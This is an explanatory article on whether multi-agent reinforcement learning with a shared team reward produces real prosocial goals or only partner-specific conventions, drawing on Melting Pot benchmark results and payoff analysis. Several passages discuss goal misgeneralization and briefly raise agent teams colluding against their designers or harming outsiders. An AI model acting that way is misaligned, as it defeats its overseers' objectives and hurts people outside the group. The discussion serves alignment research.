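# Does training on a collective reward give agents prosocial goals or exploitable conventions?

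## What does it mean to train agents on a collective reward?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts towards the behaviour that brought more of it. The designer can base the reward on each agent's own results, or give every agent the same reward based on the results of the whole group. The second kind is called a collective, shared or team reward. Agents that train on one often learn to cooperate with their training partners. It is an open question whether this training gives them a goal of benefiting others or only a habit that earns reward with familiar partners.

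In the game Clean Up, seven agents share an orchard and a river. Apples grow only while the river stays fairly clean, and an agent picks no apples while it is cleaning. Suppose a group trained on a collective reward learns to keep the river clean. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou et al., 2022), a suite of tests for such agents, describes two ways of placing the group's members among strangers. In one, four members join three strangers that eat apples and never clean. In the other, three members join four strangers that clean much of the time and do not react to newcomers that only eat. With that many cleaners already at work, the total reward is highest if the newcomers only pick apples. An agent with the goal of helping the group would therefore clean in the first case and pick apples in the second, whereas an agent that had only learned a habit of cleaning would clean in both.

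### Games, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of such a setting is the Markov game. It has states, a set of actions for each player, a transition rule and a reward rule. At every step, all the players act at once. The transition rule turns the current state and the joint action into probabilities for the next state, and the reward rule gives each player a numerical reward. Players normally see only part of the state. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents the original Melting Pot suite, in which an agent typically sees a window of 11 by 11 squares, most of it in front of the agent. The agents have to discover the rules by playing.

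A policy is the rule by which an agent acts: given what it has seen and done so far, how likely is it to take each available action? Training adjusts the policy, which in practice is a neural network. The return is the total reward an agent can expect over an episode of play, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less:

$$R_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_{i,0} + \gamma\, r_{i,1} + \gamma^2 r_{i,2} + \dots \right]$$

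Here $r_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s reward at step $t$, the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. Each reward depends on the state and on every agent's action at that step, so one agent's return depends on what all the others do.

### Individual, collective and mixed rewards

On an individual reward, agent $i$ learns to maximise $R_i$ and nothing else. On a collective reward, every agent learns to maximise the sum of all $n$ returns, or their mean:

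$$U = \sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j \qquad \text{or} \qquad \bar{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} R_j$$

When the number of players is fixed, the sum and mean of their rewards rank all outcomes identically and differ only in scale. The scale matters when a designer adds the group's reward to the agent's own, because in a large group the sum would outweigh the agent's own reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) note this in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* and use the average in their five-player experiments.

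Between the two extremes lies a continuous range. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, let each agent keep a share $s$ of its own reward and split the rest equally among its co-players:

$$R'_i = s R_i + \frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Setting $s = 1$ gives the individual reward. Setting $s = 1/n$ weights every player's return equally, which gives the mean form of the collective reward. When $s$ is below $1/n$, an agent gives each other player's return more weight than its own. Peysakhovich and Lerer use the same mixture for two players, with a weight $\alpha$ on the partner's reward. They mostly keep $\alpha$ at or below $0.5$, because a more selfless agent may learn to hurt itself without increasing the total reward.

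A simplified version of an example from Willis and colleagues shows how the weights affect whether agents contribute. Four players have a dollar each and may put it into a pot, which is doubled and split equally, so each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to every player. An agent trained on its individual reward loses 50 cents by contributing. An agent trained on the summed reward gains a dollar, because it counts all four players' 50 cents against the dollar it gave up. On the mixture, an agent gains $0.5 - s$ by contributing, where $s$ is the share of its own reward it keeps, so it is better off contributing as long as it keeps less than half. Willis and colleagues call this threshold the game's self-interest level, which is the largest share agents can keep while they all still prefer to cooperate.

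An individual reward gives an agent a clearer learning signal, since it depends largely on the agent's own actions, but it leaves any conflict between the agent and the group in place. A collective reward removes that conflict and suits a designer who runs the whole team and cares about the total. However, Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that when an agent has little influence on other agents' rewards, adding those rewards to its own makes the signal more variable and may slow learning. Working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result is called the credit assignment problem. An agent that cannot tell its own contribution from its partners' may learn to do very little. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) cites this "lazy agent problem" as a reason why naively optimising the group's reward does not work.

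A designer can also change the mixture during training, as OpenAI did with OpenAI Five, its system for Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a setting called team spirit, $\tau$, which runs from 0 (the agent's own reward) to 1 (the team's mean). The designers started at 0.3 to get a clearer signal and raised it to 1.0 because they wanted the team to succeed. At 0.3, a player's own reward has a weight of 0.76 and each teammate's has a weight of 0.06.

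### The standard games

Most experiments on these rewards use a handful of games, most of which are sequential social dilemmas. These games last many steps, and each agent gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if everyone does. Hughes and colleagues separate two motives for defecting, or choosing the selfish option. An agent defects out of greed when it does better by exploiting a cooperator than by cooperating with it. It defects out of fear when cooperating alone would leave it worse off than if everybody defected. A game counts as a dilemma only if at least one of these motives is present.

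**Clean Up** is a public goods dilemma, in which someone must give something up to provide a resource everyone can use. Players get a reward of 1 for each apple they pick. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, which slows apple growth and, past a threshold, stops it. Cleaning works only at close range, so a cleaner has to leave the orchard and miss out on apples, while the players who stay there benefit. Players can also zap one another with a beam that removes the target for 50 steps.

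In **Commons Harvest**, agents cooperate by holding back from picking apples. Each apple is again worth 1, and a picked apple regrows with a probability that depends on how many apples remain nearby: 0.025 per step with three or more, 0.005 with two, 0.001 with one, and zero with none. If agents strip a patch bare, it stays bare for the rest of the episode. The picker gets the whole apple, while everyone shares the loss of future growth. A lone agent would have no reason to take the last apple until the episode was nearly over, but an agent in a group does, because another agent may take it first.

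In **Coins**, a game described in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), two players each have a colour and share a room where coins of both colours keep appearing. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points, so their combined score falls by 1. A cooperator leaves those coins alone, giving up 1 point so that its partner doesn't lose 2.

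The **stag hunt** and the **prisoner's dilemma** are older and simpler games in which each of two players makes a single choice. In the stag hunt, cooperating means hunting a stag, which takes two players, and defecting means taking a small but certain meal. The payoffs below come from the two Melting Pot suites, except that the 2021 version of the prisoner's dilemma used 4 instead of 5.

| Choices | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
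|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 each (total 8) | 3 each (total 6) |
| One cooperates, one defects | cooperator 0, defector 2 (total 2) | cooperator 0, defector 5 (total 5) |
| Both defect | 2 each (total 4) | 1 each (total 2) |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with a defector gives up 1 and the other player gains 4, so the total reward rises from 2 to 5. In the stag hunt, a player who hunts the stag alone loses 2 and nobody gains, so the total falls. An agent that cared only about the total would therefore cooperate even with a defector in the prisoner's dilemma, but would not hunt the stag if it knew its partner wouldn't.

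Melting Pot embeds both games in a larger world. Players walk around collecting tokens that stand for "cooperate" or "defect", and when two players interact, the mix of tokens each one carries determines its strategy. A player with three cooperate tokens and one defect token cooperates with a weight of 75%.

### Self-play

Agents usually learn these games by self-play, practising with copies of themselves or with partners that are learning at the same time. In the simplest method, each agent treats its partners as part of the environment, like the river and the trees. Leibo and colleagues base their whole test suite on the observation that one agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment. Training then finds a policy that does well with the agent's training partners and is adapted to their habits.

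In Clean Up, if one agent always ends up at the river, another can learn to stay in the orchard for good, and the group may do as well as if the two took turns. The orchard agent then does not learn what to do when nobody goes to the river. Likewise, agents get no practice with defectors once everyone in their group has stopped defecting.

Some of what agents learn this way is arbitrary. In Pure Coordination, another Melting Pot game, players gather tokens of three colours, and a pair earns more reward the more closely their colours match. Each group settles on one colour, but the collective reward doesn't determine which, since all three yield the same total. A convention is a pattern of this sort that earns reward because partners or the environment match it, and that persists when it no longer earns reward. Designers can block some conventions in advance. For example, *s³* (Jha, Faria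 and colleagues, 2026), a method for training teams of language models, gives the agents random names in every episode so that no policy can depend on a particular teammate's name.

Agents' self-play score is the return they earn with their training partners. It is the natural measure of progress, but Agapiou and colleagues warn that it can keep rising while agents merely overfit to one another's behaviour. They therefore evaluate the trained agents, called the focal population, among agents they have never met, called the background population.

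### Prosocial training and prosocial goals

In this literature, the word "prosocial" usually describes a reward. Leibo and colleagues use it for versions of their agents trained on the group's mean return. Peysakhovich and Lerer define a prosocial agent by the formula it maximises, then describe it as caring about its partner's rewards. Whether an agent trained to maximise that formula does care about its partner's rewards is in dispute. A prosocially trained agent is one trained on a collective reward, whatever its motive. A prosocial goal is a disposition to choose whatever benefits others or the group, so that the agent's behaviour changes when the beneficial action changes.

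Training on a collective reward does not guarantee a prosocial goal, because the reward depends only on behaviour in the situations that training presents. One policy might work out what would raise the group's total and do it, while another heads for the river whenever the water looks dirty. If they act alike throughout training, they earn the same return, so the reward favours neither. The first policy earns more only if training is varied enough that the second sometimes fails. In any case, cooperation is weak evidence of a prosocial goal, since a purely selfish agent will also cooperate with a partner that punishes defection.

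If the agents have learned habits, they should fail in recognisable ways. They may be exploited, continuing to cooperate with a partner that never reciprocates. They may hold incompatible conventions, so that two groups that each work smoothly fail when their members mix. Some may free-ride, leaving the work to partners because they receive the shared reward anyway. A team may also collude, cooperating in ways that defeat its designers' objective or harm people outside it. Collusion would be a concern even if the agents had a goal of benefiting the group, because "the group" in the formula includes only the agents whose returns it adds up.

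Until recently, this research used small networks in toy worlds. Developers now train teams of language models on a single reward. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) do this in *Avalon-M1* with organisations of up to nine agents, and they call it crucial for alignment to learn how multi-agent objectives generalise. The reasons for sharing the reward have not changed. In one task that Jha and colleagues use, each agent holds a private number and the team must produce the full list. An agent with an individual reward gains nothing by sending its own number, which helps only its teammates, so it does best to wait for theirs. If all of them wait, nobody can answer. A shared reward removes this dilemma because every agent gains when any one of them gets the list right.

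Jha and colleagues reward every team member for the team's best outcome rather than for the sum or mean of its outcomes. With a sum, larger teams would earn more just for being larger. A mean would reward each agent for being right itself, which they think encourages agents to solve the problem separately and then argue until they agree.

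## How could a test tell a prosocial goal from a convention?

An obvious test is to pair a prosocially trained agent with a partner that always defects. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, an agent that keeps cooperating while the defector profits hasn't necessarily just learned a habit, because an agent with the goal of benefiting the pair would do the same. Whether being exploited is evidence against a prosocial goal depends on the payoffs.

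### Three games against a defector

Game theorists write $R$ for each player's payoff when both cooperate and $P$ when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) defines a prisoner's dilemma as a game where $T > R > P > S$ and $2R > T + S$. The standard values of $T$, $R$, $P$ and $S$, which are 5, 3, 1 and 0, meet both conditions. So do 4, 3, 2 and −1, called the harsher dilemma here. A selfish player defects in both games. The table compares the pair's total reward in these games and in a stag hunt where two stag hunters get 4 each, a hare hunter always gets 3, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing.

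| Pair's total | Standard dilemma (5, 3, 1, 0) | Harsher dilemma (4, 3, 2, −1) | Stag hunt (4, 3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| One cooperates, one defects | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Best choice for the total against a defector | Cooperate | Defect | Hunt hare |

A group maximiser always picks the action with the highest expected total payoff. Against a defector, it cooperates in the standard dilemma but hunts hare in the stag hunt. It also defects in the harsher dilemma, because cooperating would lower its own payoff by 3 and raise its partner's by only 2. An agent with a fixed convention of cooperating cooperates in all three games.

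In general, a group maximiser cooperates with a defector if $S + T$ is greater than $2P$. *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* (Hill, Brown and Paarporn, 2024) derives the same condition for large populations. Its altruists choose whichever action would raise the population's average payoff, so when everyone else defects, they cooperate only if $S + T$ exceeds $2P$.

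An agent often has to choose before it knows what its partner will do. If the partner cooperates with probability $p$, a group maximiser in the harsher dilemma cooperates when

$$6p + 3(1-p) > 3p + 4(1-p),$$

which means when $p$ is above 1/4. In the stag hunt its threshold is 3/8, while a selfish player needs $p$ to be above 3/4 before it will risk hunting the stag. Partners that hunt stag about half the time would therefore separate a group maximiser from a selfish agent. In the standard dilemma a group maximiser cooperates whatever $p$ is.

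### Why training may not favour the goal

Suppose pairs of agents play the standard dilemma for ten rounds per episode and train on the summed reward. Training might produce a group maximiser, an always-cooperate policy, or a partner-specific convention that cooperates as long as the partner moves as its training partners did and otherwise defects. With a familiar partner, each of these policies cooperates in all ten rounds and the pair earns 60, so the reward favours none of them.

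Adding partners that always defect would count against the partner-specific convention, which would earn a total of 2 per round with them when cooperating would have earned 5. It would not count against the always-cooperate policy, because cooperating yields the higher total in any single round of this game, whatever the partner does. That policy is therefore already optimal with partners whose later moves do not depend on the agent's. A group maximiser could do better than always cooperating only with partners that become more cooperative after it defects, or if the designer also varied the payoffs.

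Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute the outcome in such cases to the learning method's built-in tendencies and to chance, such as the network's random starting values. In one of their experiments, an agent received a reward of 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which gave no reward but destroyed a monster on contact. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In 200-step tests, they often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

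### What each policy does when something changes

The table below gives the predictions for the three policies. Totals are for the pair in one round. The row on helping shows how much helping changes the pair's total.

| What changes | Group maximiser | Always-cooperate policy | Partner-specific convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner: always defects, standard dilemma | Cooperates (5) | Cooperates (5) | Defects (2) |
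| Partner: a stranger that defects once, then always cooperates, standard dilemma | Cooperates (6 once the stranger cooperates) | Cooperates (6) | Defects (5) |
| Payoffs: harsher dilemma, partner defects | Defects (4) | Cooperates (3) | Defects (4) |
| Payoffs: stag hunt, partner hunts hare | Hunts hare (6) | Hunts stag (3) | Hunts hare (6) |
| Cost of helping: rises from 1 to 4, while a familiar partner still gains 3 | Stops helping (0) | Keeps helping (−1) | Keeps helping (−1) |
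| Environment: Clean Up, where others already clean enough | Picks apples | Cleans | Keeps the role it had in training |

The two prisoner's dilemmas together separate all three policies, though no single row does. Against a defector, the group maximiser cooperates in the standard dilemma and defects in the harsher one. The always-cooperate policy cooperates in both, and the partner-specific convention defects in both. A selfish agent also defects in both, so a tester would need another test to distinguish it from the convention, such as a single round with a familiar partner.

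Psychologists have long used a test like the one in the row on helping. *Goal-directed, habitual and Pavlovian prosocial behavior* (Gęsiarz and Crockett, 2015) describes this devaluation procedure, in which rats learn to press a lever for sweetened water and experimenters then pair the water with a chemical that causes nausea. Rats with little training stop pressing the lever, but those with extensive training keep pressing it even though they no longer want the water. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour goal-directed and the second habitual.

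Gęsiarz and Crockett compare this to an experiment on charitable giving. The experimenters topped up every donation to $10, so the charity got the same amount whatever participants gave, yet people still gave away about 20% of their money. One explanation is a "warm glow", in which people value the act of giving whatever its result. However, each donation also saved the experimenters money, and a later study that controlled for concern about the experimenter found a smaller effect. Some of the giving that looked pointless may therefore have been meant to help the experimenters, a motive the original design had not ruled out.

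Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, came close to running such a test. They trained a language model on the summed payoff in a prisoner's dilemma, then gave it four games with other payoffs. It kept cooperating even where defecting served the group, as an always-cooperate policy would. They also ran tests with the action labels swapped, since a model may learn to produce a particular label whatever the action does. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the new games were too similar to the training game to show that the model's learning would generalise. The similarity also makes the model's failure to defect for the group's benefit hard to interpret, because it may have mistaken the new games for the old one.

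An agent that responds to payoffs need not have a prosocial goal. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) varied the payoffs for language models that received a score for how similar their partner was to them. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 made no qualitative difference to their choices, as expected of a group maximiser, because the best action stays the same. When cooperating gave the partner more but required the same sacrifice, the models began to cooperate at lower similarity scores. A selfish agent might do that too, if it expects a similar partner to make the same choice as itself. A group maximiser would have cooperated at every similarity score, because in this kind of game the partner always gains more from cooperation than the cooperator gives up.

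Tests can also use settings further from the training game. *Pedagogical Games* trained models with explicit moral rewards on purely numerical games. The models' harmful actions then fell by up to 35% in interactive environments with unrelated content, but only after training on repeated public goods games, not pairwise games of reciprocity. A convention tied to particular partners would not lead us to expect this drop, but a general habit of restraint would. To rule out such a habit, the new environments would have to include cases where the usually harmful action helps.

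### Failures of goal and failures of competence

An agent may also have the prosocial goal but fail to act on it because it does not recognise the new situation. If it cooperates with a defector in the harsher dilemma, it may have missed the change in payoffs or its partner's defection. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes an agent that fails to do anything sensible in a new setting from one that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal. The second kind of agent might, for instance, avoid obstacles competently on its way to the wrong place.

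Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent. Its task was to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, an expert partner visited them in the correct order, so the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, a failure of competence. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always went in a wrong order, the agent followed this partner skilfully around the obstacles and lost more and more reward. The agent could observe its own past rewards, so it had the information it needed to stop, but it kept following a convention that earned reward only with an expert.

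Their definitions make the distinction testable. A model is capable of a task in some setting if it can learn to do the task well there with little tuning compared with training from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with the goal of doing that task if it already does the task well there without tuning. A failure of goal occurs when the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal. These definitions do not require the model to represent a goal internally or to want anything, although some philosophical accounts of goals require more than behaviour.

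If an agent cooperates with defectors in the harsher dilemma, a tester could briefly train it there on the total reward. If it learns to defect much faster than a new agent would, it was already capable of defecting. This evidence is imperfect because the extra training might change what the agent pursues as well as reveal what it can do. The tester could also check the agent's understanding separately, for example by asking a language model which choice gives the higher total, or by rewarding another kind of agent for predicting its partner's next move.

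*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses a design that could help here. Language models play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against fixed partners while the researchers change only how they present the game. For example, they reword it in terms of morality or risk, or give the history of play as a story instead of a table. They measure how much the rate of cooperation changes. The presentation doesn't affect which action gives the higher total, so a large change would suggest that the wording was influencing the model's choices. If a tester changed the payoffs as well, they could not tell whether the wording or the payoffs had changed the model's behaviour.

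The two failures can be hard to tell apart in practice. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that pursuing the wrong goal may make a system perform incompetently. In Clean Up, if every agent in a group has a convention of cleaning, nobody picks apples and the group scores zero, just as it would if the agents had never learned to play.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that giving an agent a better model of its environment would probably reduce failures of competence but could make a wrong goal more harmful, because the agent would pursue it more effectively. If a prosocial agent cooperates with defectors only because it can't detect them, teaching it to detect them should help. But an agent that has learned to benefit only familiar partners might use the same skill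 to exclude strangers.

### Defection that serves the group

In repeated play, a group maximiser may also defect now to get more cooperation later. Suppose its partner in the standard dilemma is defecting but would return to cooperating permanently after one round of punishment. If the agent keeps cooperating, the total stays at 5 per round. If it defects for one round, the total falls to 2 and then rises to 6, which makes up the loss after three rounds of mutual cooperation. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, note that when an agent commits to tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's previous move, its partner does best by cooperating. Conditional cooperation can therefore come from a selfish goal or a prosocial one.

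Testers can reduce this ambiguity by using a partner that never responds to punishment, such as one that always defects or plays at random. A group maximiser may still reasonably punish for a few rounds while it learns that punishment has no effect on its partner. Its later choices are more informative, as are its choices in a round it knows is the last.

Two group maximisers can also get stuck defecting against each other. In the harsher dilemma, mutual cooperation gives a total of 6 and mutual defection gives 4, but if only one of them switches from defecting to cooperating, the total drops to 3, so neither gains by switching alone. Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, proves a related result for players who value their partner's payoff to some degree but don't know how much their partner values theirs. When the loss from cooperating with a defector ($P - S$) is large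 compared with the gain from exploiting a cooperator ($T - R$), everyone cooperating and nobody cooperating can both be stable under the same payoff matrix and the same correct beliefs about how altruistic people are. Two equally altruistic groups could therefore behave in opposite ways.

Altruists can even do worse than selfish agents. In one of Hill and colleagues' examples, a selfish population defects and averages 20 per player. An altruistic population can be at an equilibrium where 47% cooperate and the average is about 16, because no individual can raise the average by switching. This equilibrium is fragile, since a small shift either way would give the altruists a reason to move further from it. Still, a low average doesn't prove that the agents lack a prosocial goal.

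### Whose payoffs to count

A test can also go wrong by scoring only the tested agent's payoff. Against a defector in the standard dilemma, a group maximiser earns 0 and its partner 5, while a selfish agent and its partner earn 1 each. Such a test ranks the selfish agent higher, even though its pair earns 2 in total and the group maximiser's pair earns 5. Melting Pot's main score works this way, because it averages only the focal agents' returns.

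As a secondary measure, Leibo and colleagues recorded the returns of the background agents in tests where background agents were the majority. On average, they earned more alongside prosocially trained agents than alongside agents trained on their individual reward. The main exceptions were cooking and chemistry games that the prosocially trained agents had not learned to play well, which points to a lack of skill. The higher returns show that the training benefited strangers, but a policy of always cooperating could have produced those returns as easily as a prosocial goal.

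Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, found a related problem in a contest based on Melting Pot, in which 23 teams entered agents and the final round used 51 unseen scenarios. They used labels for the social abilities each scenario required, such as reciprocity or following conventions, to estimate which abilities each entry had. The higher-scoring entries tended to do especially well in scenarios that required none of these abilities, and some lower-scoring entries did better on reciprocity and conventions, so a high score was weak evidence of prosocial ability. But like the score, the estimates rest on focal returns, so an entry that gave up some of its own return to help strangers would appear unable to cooperate with them.

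Peysakhovich and Lerer use three measures. SelfMatch is what an agent earns with a copy of itself. Safety is what it earns against a defector, minus what a defector earns against another defector. IncentC is how much more the agent's partner earns by cooperating than by defecting. In a single round of the standard dilemma, an always-cooperate policy and a group maximiser both score 3, −1 and −2 on these measures. In the harsher dilemma, the always-cooperate policy scores 3, −3 and −1, while a group maximiser that can tell which partner it faces, and cooperates with its copy, scores 3, 0 and 1. So the measures can separate the two policies, but only if the tester changes the payoffs.

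A fair test needs separate records of what the tested agents, their partners, and anyone else affected by their actions earn. It also needs a record of the agents' actions in each round and a check that they understand the new situation. For each set of partners, it needs two reference points: the highest total that any policy could reach with them and the total that a selfish agent reaches. Against a defector in the standard dilemma, the highest total is 5 and the selfish agent's total is 2, so a prosocial goal could make a difference. In the harsher dilemma both totals are 4, so an agent that reaches the highest total may still be selfish.

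## Does collective reward produce cooperation, and does it last with unfamiliar partners?

Agents trained on a collective reward usually cooperate better with their training partners than agents trained on individual rewards. With strangers, the results depend on the game. In the first Melting Pot tests, prosocially trained agents mostly kept their advantage in Clean Up, but they did worse on average across all the games. In a stag hunt with strangers who hunted hare, they earned little more than agents that acted at random.

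### With training partners

McKee and colleagues trained selfish and prosocial agents to play Coins for 50 million steps. The selfish agents soon learned to collect coins but never learned to leave their partner's coins alone, and the pair's combined return stayed around zero. Each coin an agent takes raises the combined return by 1 if it is the agent's own and lowers it by 1 if it is the partner's, so agents that took both kinds about equally often would get a combined return near zero. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to avoid their partner's, and the combined return rose markedly.

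Their reward was not a plain sum. It used a technique called Social Value Orientation, which sets a target for how reward should be split between an agent and the others. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, a suite of nine social dilemma games, write it as

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\bigl|\theta^{\text{target}} - \theta\bigr|, \qquad \theta = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right)$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward, $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others, and $w$ sets how much a departure from the target costs. McKee and colleagues' prosocial agents had a target of 45°, which means equal rewards. They therefore lost reward when their partner earned less than they did, and also when it earned more. This is a close relative of the collective reward, but it favours an equal split as well as a high total.

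Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that, in stag hunts, adding the partner's reward to an agent's own makes learning more likely to end in the better outcome, according to the summary in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022). The thresholds worked out earlier show why. Early in training, a partner still acting at random hunts stag about half the time. That is often enough to make hunting stag the better choice for the pair but not for a selfish agent, so a collective reward pushes the agent towards stag and an individual reward pushes it towards hare. As the partner learns the same thing, hunting stag becomes even safer.

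In Clean Up, pairs of agents trained on collective reward earned more in total than pairs trained on individual rewards, but much less than pairs trained on a reward that favoured equal returns. Wei and colleagues used a hard version of the game, where the cleaning beam failed half the time. Over ten runs, pairs trained on their mean reward earned a total of about 180 per episode, compared with 120 for pairs on individual rewards. In all ten runs, one agent did the cleaning and the other did almost none. The researchers also tried a reward that put a weight of 0.7 on the partner's return and favoured equal returns. With that reward, both agents cleaned in nine of the ten runs and the pair earned about 310, though the total amount of cleaning was nearly the same.

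Their results in Harvest, a version of Commons Harvest, had the same order, though they came from a single training run. Pairs trained on the mean reward earned a total of about 580 per episode, compared with 490 for individual rewards and 720 for the reward with the fairness term. Pairs trained on the mean reward still picked the map almost bare by the end of the episode. A collective reward makes the best group behaviour the most rewarding one, but agents can still fail to learn it.

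### How Melting Pot tests agents among strangers

All these scores come from agents playing with familiar partners. Leibo and colleagues built the first Melting Pot suite in 2021 to test agents with unfamiliar ones. It has 21 games and about 85 test scenarios. Each scenario keeps the rules and map of a game the agents know but adds players they have never met. To create these players, the researchers trained bots on special rewards, such as a reward for cleaning, and sometimes linked several learned behaviours with a simple script. For example, one bot in Clean Up cleans only while other players are cleaning.

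The researchers tested three learning algorithms: A3C, an established general method; V-MPO, a newer one that had done well in single-player games; and OPRE, which was designed for multiplayer games. They trained one version of each algorithm on individual rewards and another, the prosocial version, on the group's mean reward. They left out the prosocial version in four games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because the mean reward there is always zero, which left 17 games for the comparison. Each agent trained for a billion steps, and each version of each algorithm had only one training run per game.

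For a game with seven players, the researchers trained seven agents together. At test time the agents stop learning, and the tester fills each focal place at random from the seven, with repeats allowed. A test group may therefore include two copies of one agent and leave out another, even one that did all the cleaning during training. Leibo and colleagues intended the random draw to penalise fixed divisions of labour, but a drop in score can therefore come from reshuffling familiar agents as well as from meeting strangers.

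The scenarios differ in who is in the majority. In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the strangers, and the scenario usually tests whether their cooperation survives a few visitors. In visitor mode, the strangers are the majority, and a focal agent often does best by adapting to their habits. Some scenarios split the places equally. Universalization mode has no strangers. The tester draws one agent and fills every place with copies of it to see what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

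The main measure is the focal per-capita return, which is the average return of the focal players. To compare games with different scales, the researchers rescale it so that the worst agent in a scenario scores 0 and the best scores 1. The worst is usually an agent that acts at random, and the best is usually an "exploiter" trained in that scenario on its individual reward. For example, when OPRE agents visited a population of hare hunters, those trained on individual rewards earned 26.4. A random agent earned 1.3 and an exploiter 54.4, so their score was about 0.47. OPRE agents trained on the collective reward earned 2.4, a score of about 0.02.

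### What happened in the first tests

On average, prosocially trained agents scored lower than agents trained on individual rewards. Leibo and colleagues attribute this partly to overfitting, because defectors can exploit agents that met only cooperators in training. They also point to the difficulty of learning from a shared reward, including the lazy agent problem. The table shows how much the result varied. Each entry is the range of average returns per focal player across the three algorithms.

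| Game and partners | Individual reward | Collective reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up: training partners | 0 | 37–189 |
| Clean Up: joined by three free-riders | 0 | 4–28 |
| Clean Up: visiting four cleaners | 92–331 | 291–380 |
| Commons Harvest: training partners | 16 | 51–66 |
| Commons Harvest: joined by two overharvesters | 16 | 16–25 |
| Commons Harvest: joined by six overharvesters | 16–17 | 6–13 |
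| Prisoner's dilemma: training partners | 7 | 19–23 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: joined by two defectors | 7 | 6–7 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: visiting seven cooperators | 21–31 | 6 |
| Stag hunt: training partners | 27–30 | 25–42 |
| Stag hunt: visiting seven stag hunters | 30–34 | 16–21 |
| Stag hunt: visiting seven hare hunters | 21–29 | 2–7 |

Clean Up provides the strongest evidence for collective reward. Agents on individual rewards never learned to keep the river clean and earned nothing among themselves, while all three prosocially trained groups learned to clean it. The prosocially trained groups also kept some apples growing when three free-riders joined them, which neither the agents on individual rewards nor the exploiters managed. When one visitor would clean only if somebody else did, the prosocially trained groups earned 125 to 251 per player and the others earned 36 to 77. But in three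 scenarios where the visitors did much of the cleaning unprompted, prosocially trained OPRE agents did worse than OPRE agents without prosocial training.

When newcomers visit four committed cleaners, the case described at the start, the group does best if the newcomers only pick apples. An exploiter earned 723 there, about twice as much as the prosocially trained agents. The prosocial agents may have spent time on unneeded cleaning, as agents with a cleaning habit would, or they may have been slow pickers. The returns are consistent with either explanation. The agents trained on individual rewards are a poor comparison because they had trained beside a river that nobody cleaned and so had little practice at picking apples.

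In Commons Harvest, the advantage of prosocial training shrank as the number of uncooperative strangers grew. Agents trained on individual rewards stripped the orchard and earned 16 each, about half of what agents moving at random earned. Prosocially trained agents earned three to four times as much with their training partners. With two overharvesters among the 16 players, most of that gain disappeared, and with six, the prosocially trained agents did worse than those trained on individual rewards. Some of this loss may reflect how the test counts apples. An apple picked by a stranger adds as much to the group's total as one picked by a focal agent, but it adds nothing to the focal score.

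### How much of the deficit could a prosocial goal explain?

This problem is clearest in the prisoner's dilemma, where the payoffs in this version of the suite were 4, 3, 1 and 0. As in the standard dilemma, a visitor that wanted to help the group would cooperate with both cooperators and defectors, though it would prefer to seek out cooperators. Either way, the main score would rank it below a selfish agent.

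The rules of the game widen the gap. After two players interact, the one with the lower reward leaves the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. If their rewards are equal, the player that started the interaction stays. A defector that meets a cooperator therefore always stays, keeps its tokens and can immediately look for another partner, while a cooperator that meets another cooperator may have to leave. An agent that cared only about the total reward would have little reason to mind which player left, so it might spend many steps out of the game because unfamiliar partners started interactions first.

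But generosity does not fully explain the loss. A cooperative visitor among seven cooperators is in much the same position as it was during training, yet prosocially trained agents earned about 20 each in training and about 6 among these strangers. The strangers were not exploiting them by defecting, so the loss must have come from the removal rule, from the agents' dependence on their old partners' habits, or from both.

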